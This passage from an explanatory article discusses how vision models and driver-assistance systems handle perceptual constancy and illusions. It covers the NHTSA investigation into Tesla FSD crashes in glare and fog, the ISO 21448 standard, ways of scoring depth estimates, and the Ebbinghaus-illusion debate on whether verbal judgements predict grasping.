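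Like a constancy test, the paired questions change the image while the correct answer stays the same, but they don't ask about a measured property of the object. Pointing to a cup in dim light doesn't show that a model knows how large or how dark the cup is, and neither does finding an object that occupies a small part of the image.

None of the three benchmarks tests constancy directly. Researchers could extend the RoboStressBench design by rendering an object at several distances and asking a model how tall the object is, or by rendering a grey card under several lamps and asking which sample the card matches. They could then calculate a Thouless ratio for each model. Rendering would be more reliable than editing photographs, because an image editor may not change the luminance of each surface by the physically correct amount.

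### Crashes in glare and fog

Official investigations show how driver-assistance systems fail in real traffic. The most relevant one concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras, as Tesla began removing radar in 2021.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began the investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this stage typically precedes a recall.

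The alleged defect is in the software that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

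NHTSA made 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately FSD measures relative speed in each. It also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

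Regulators also investigate the opposite error, unnecessary braking. On 2 July 2026, the date of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A system that ignores more false alarms may also ignore more real obstacles. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla what trade-offs it had observed after reducing false braking in poor visibility.

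These cases are weak evidence about constancy. NHTSA describes vehicles that FSD lost or never detected, and does not mention misjudged size or distance. From outside the car, late braking looks the same whether the software failed to detect the vehicle ahead, detected it but overestimated the distance, or judged the distance correctly and chose the wrong response. Telling these causes apart would require comparing the software's recorded distance estimates with the true distances.

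NHTSA has asked for video, vehicle logs and reconstructions of FSD's planned path, so it may be able to find out. The public probably won't see most of this material. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about redacted federal records. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

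A crash also has no matched control, such as a drive by the same car along the same road without the glare. On a test track, researchers could place a dummy at known distances, add artificial fog in steps, and record the software's estimates at each step. The human results suggest this would be worth doing. In Holway and Boring's corridor, people's size judgements moved steadily towards the size of the retinal image as cues disappeared, although they could still see the circle. If a driving system behaves similarly, its distance estimates could become dangerously wrong in fog too thin to hide the dummy, and a test that records only whether the system detects the dummy would miss this.

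The relative speed measurement that NHTSA requested could expose part of such an error. In the example of the child, the wrong height multiplied both the apparent distance and the apparent closing speed by 1.55. A system with this kind of error would therefore also misjudge relative speed, at least if it derives speed from its distance estimates.

### Hazards without a fault

In the example of the child, the car hits the child even though the camera works and the program runs as written. Car makers have a standard for hazards that arise without a fault, ISO 21448, published in June 2022. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults.

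ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which it divides into two kinds. One is a gap in the specification, such as no requirement to handle pedestrians shorter than 1.4 metres. The other is a limit on performance, such as a network that often mistakes children for adults even though the specification includes children. The standard excludes deliberate abuse and is not meant for functions such as airbags, which already have well-established safety methods.

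A second edition, due to replace the 2022 one, reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO. A committee is also reviewing ISO's draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which applies the same principles to diggers and similar machines.

ISO 21448 provides a framework for arguing that a vehicle is safe and guidance on supporting that argument. Constancy tests could supply some of that support if researchers express the results as limits on error. Suppose the car in the example starts to react at an estimated distance of 30 metres. It needs 27.7 metres to stop, so its estimates may exceed the true distance by no more than about 8%. Software that assumes everyone is 1.7 metres tall would exceed that limit even for a 1.5-metre adult, whose distance it would overestimate by 13%. A test with dummies of different heights, at different distances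 and in different light, would show whether and where the system exceeds the limit.

### Three scores that can disagree

Researchers can score the same output for physical accuracy, similarity to human judgement, or stability across views. Suppose an artist has painted a hole on a flat road, and people who see a photograph of it, whole or cropped, mistake the painting for a real hole. The table shows how three imaginary depth estimators would score.

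| Estimate | Physically accurate | Similar to people | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road in both the whole photograph and the cropped one | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hole in both | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flat road in the whole photograph, hole in the cropped one | Only in the whole photograph | Only in the cropped one | No |

Whether accuracy is a good measure for a vehicle depends on how researchers average the errors. Nguyen and colleagues, who collected photographs of such paintings, argue that the usual averages cannot distinguish a slight error everywhere from one large phantom obstacle. A depth map has an average error of 2 centimetres if every point is wrong by 2 centimetres, but also if 1% of the points are wrong by 2 metres and the rest are perfect. In the second case, the car may brake hard for nothing. The usual averages also treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although overestimating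 the distance to a pedestrian is usually more dangerous.

Researchers can measure stability without knowing the true depth. Nguyen and colleagues' instability score, which compares whole and cropped photographs, was about five times higher for paintings than for copies with the illusion edited out. The WROP raters' check on hidden objects also tests stability.

A stable estimate can still be wrong. Software that mistakes a child for an adult in every frame will report a height of 1.7 metres at every distance. Stability tests can therefore show that a system is unreliable, but not that its estimates are correct.

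Matching human perception is a poor goal if it includes human errors. A car that mistook the painted hole for a real one, as people do, might swerve to avoid it. A model that copied human lightness judgements would also copy their incomplete constancy, since those judgements still shift somewhat with the lighting.

Similarity to human perception may still be useful when a person has to supervise the machine. A driver who knows that fog makes it hard to see may expect the car to have trouble too, and take over. The driver cannot anticipate a failure caused by something people do not notice, such as the grain in a rendered shadow that some networks learned to use. In the FSD case, NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system was impaired. It asked Tesla how well owners' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility.

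A supervisor is most useful when they notice what the machine misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system misses 1 hazard in 100 and its driver misses 1 in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 hazard in 2,000. If they find the same scenes difficult, and the driver therefore misses half of the hazards that the system misses, both miss 1 in 200, which is ten times as many.

Good warnings would let drivers anticipate failures without the system having to make the same errors they do, but only if the system detects when it cannot see. Evaluations of vehicles should therefore give the most weight to physical accuracy and penalise errors more heavily when they delay braking. Comparisons with people are more useful for deciding what to tell the driver than for setting a target for the system's vision.

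### Whether answers predict actions

Many tests of VLMs score verbal answers, but a robot's safety depends on its movements. Psychologists have used the Ebbinghaus figure since the 1990s to debate whether people's verbal reports and movements can diverge.

In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale replaced the figure's central circles with thin discs that people could pick up. Participants chose which disc to pick up according to whether the two looked the same size, and their choices showed that the illusion affected their judgement. But how far they opened their finger and thumb as they reached depended mostly on the disc's true size. This fitted Goodale and David Milner's theory that the brain has one visual pathway for recognising things and another for guiding action.

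Volker Franz and colleagues replied in 2000 that the two tasks were not equivalent. People judged the discs by comparing both at once, each in its own ring, but they only had to attend to one disc to grasp it. When people judged one disc at a time, the illusion affected judgement and grip by similar amounts.

The measurements also need a common scale. Suppose an illusion changes people's judgements of a disc's size by 1 millimetre and their grip by 0.8 millimetres. If their grip also widens by only 0.8 millimetres when the disc really grows by 1 millimetre, the illusion has had the same effect on both.

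Some defenders of the two-pathway theory suggested that the surrounding circles affect the grip because the fingers avoid them as obstacles, not because of the illusion. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 144 people in four laboratories and found that the illusion did affect grasping and that obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect. Goodale and Robert Whitwell disputed their interpretation, and the disagreement continues, but it is now hard to defend the claim that the Ebbinghaus illusion has no effect on grasping.

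Different parts of one action can also depend on different information. In 1996, Eli Brenner and Jeroen Smeets placed discs on a background that made them look larger or smaller. The illusion changed how much force people used to lift a disc but not how far they opened their hand. Smeets and Brenner later proposed that people guide each finger to a position on the object's edge, which does not require estimating the object's size.

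Some robots are designed in a similar way, with a VLM that chooses the object and a separate program that uses a depth camera to position the gripper. An illusion that affects the VLM's answers might have no effect on the grip, but it could still make the robot choose the wrong cup when someone asks for the larger one. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into robot control signals, has no such division. An error in its answers seems more likely to affect its movements, but this needs testing.

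The IS-Bench results allow a rough comparison of what agents say with what they do, though for household hazards rather than illusions. Before each task, the agents described the risks they could foresee, and these answers were a poor guide to their actions. Across the 16 models, the share of risks named correlates only weakly with the share of safety conditions met while acting (about 0.39, calculated from the published scores). InternVL3-8B named 27% of the risks and met 54% of the conditions, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B named 38% and met 14%. Some of this mismatch comes from agents that could barely carry out the tasks, and some from routine actions such as closing a cupboard, which an agent can do without considering the danger.

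A direct test would put the Ebbinghaus discs in front of a robot arm. Researchers would ask the model which disc is larger, tell it to pick up each one, and measure how far the gripper opens before contact. They would also need discs that actually differ in size, to measure how much the gripper's opening changes per millimetre of disc diameter, and discs without rings as matched controls. Memorised captions would not specify how far to open a gripper, so the movement could show how the model represents size better than its verbal answer does.
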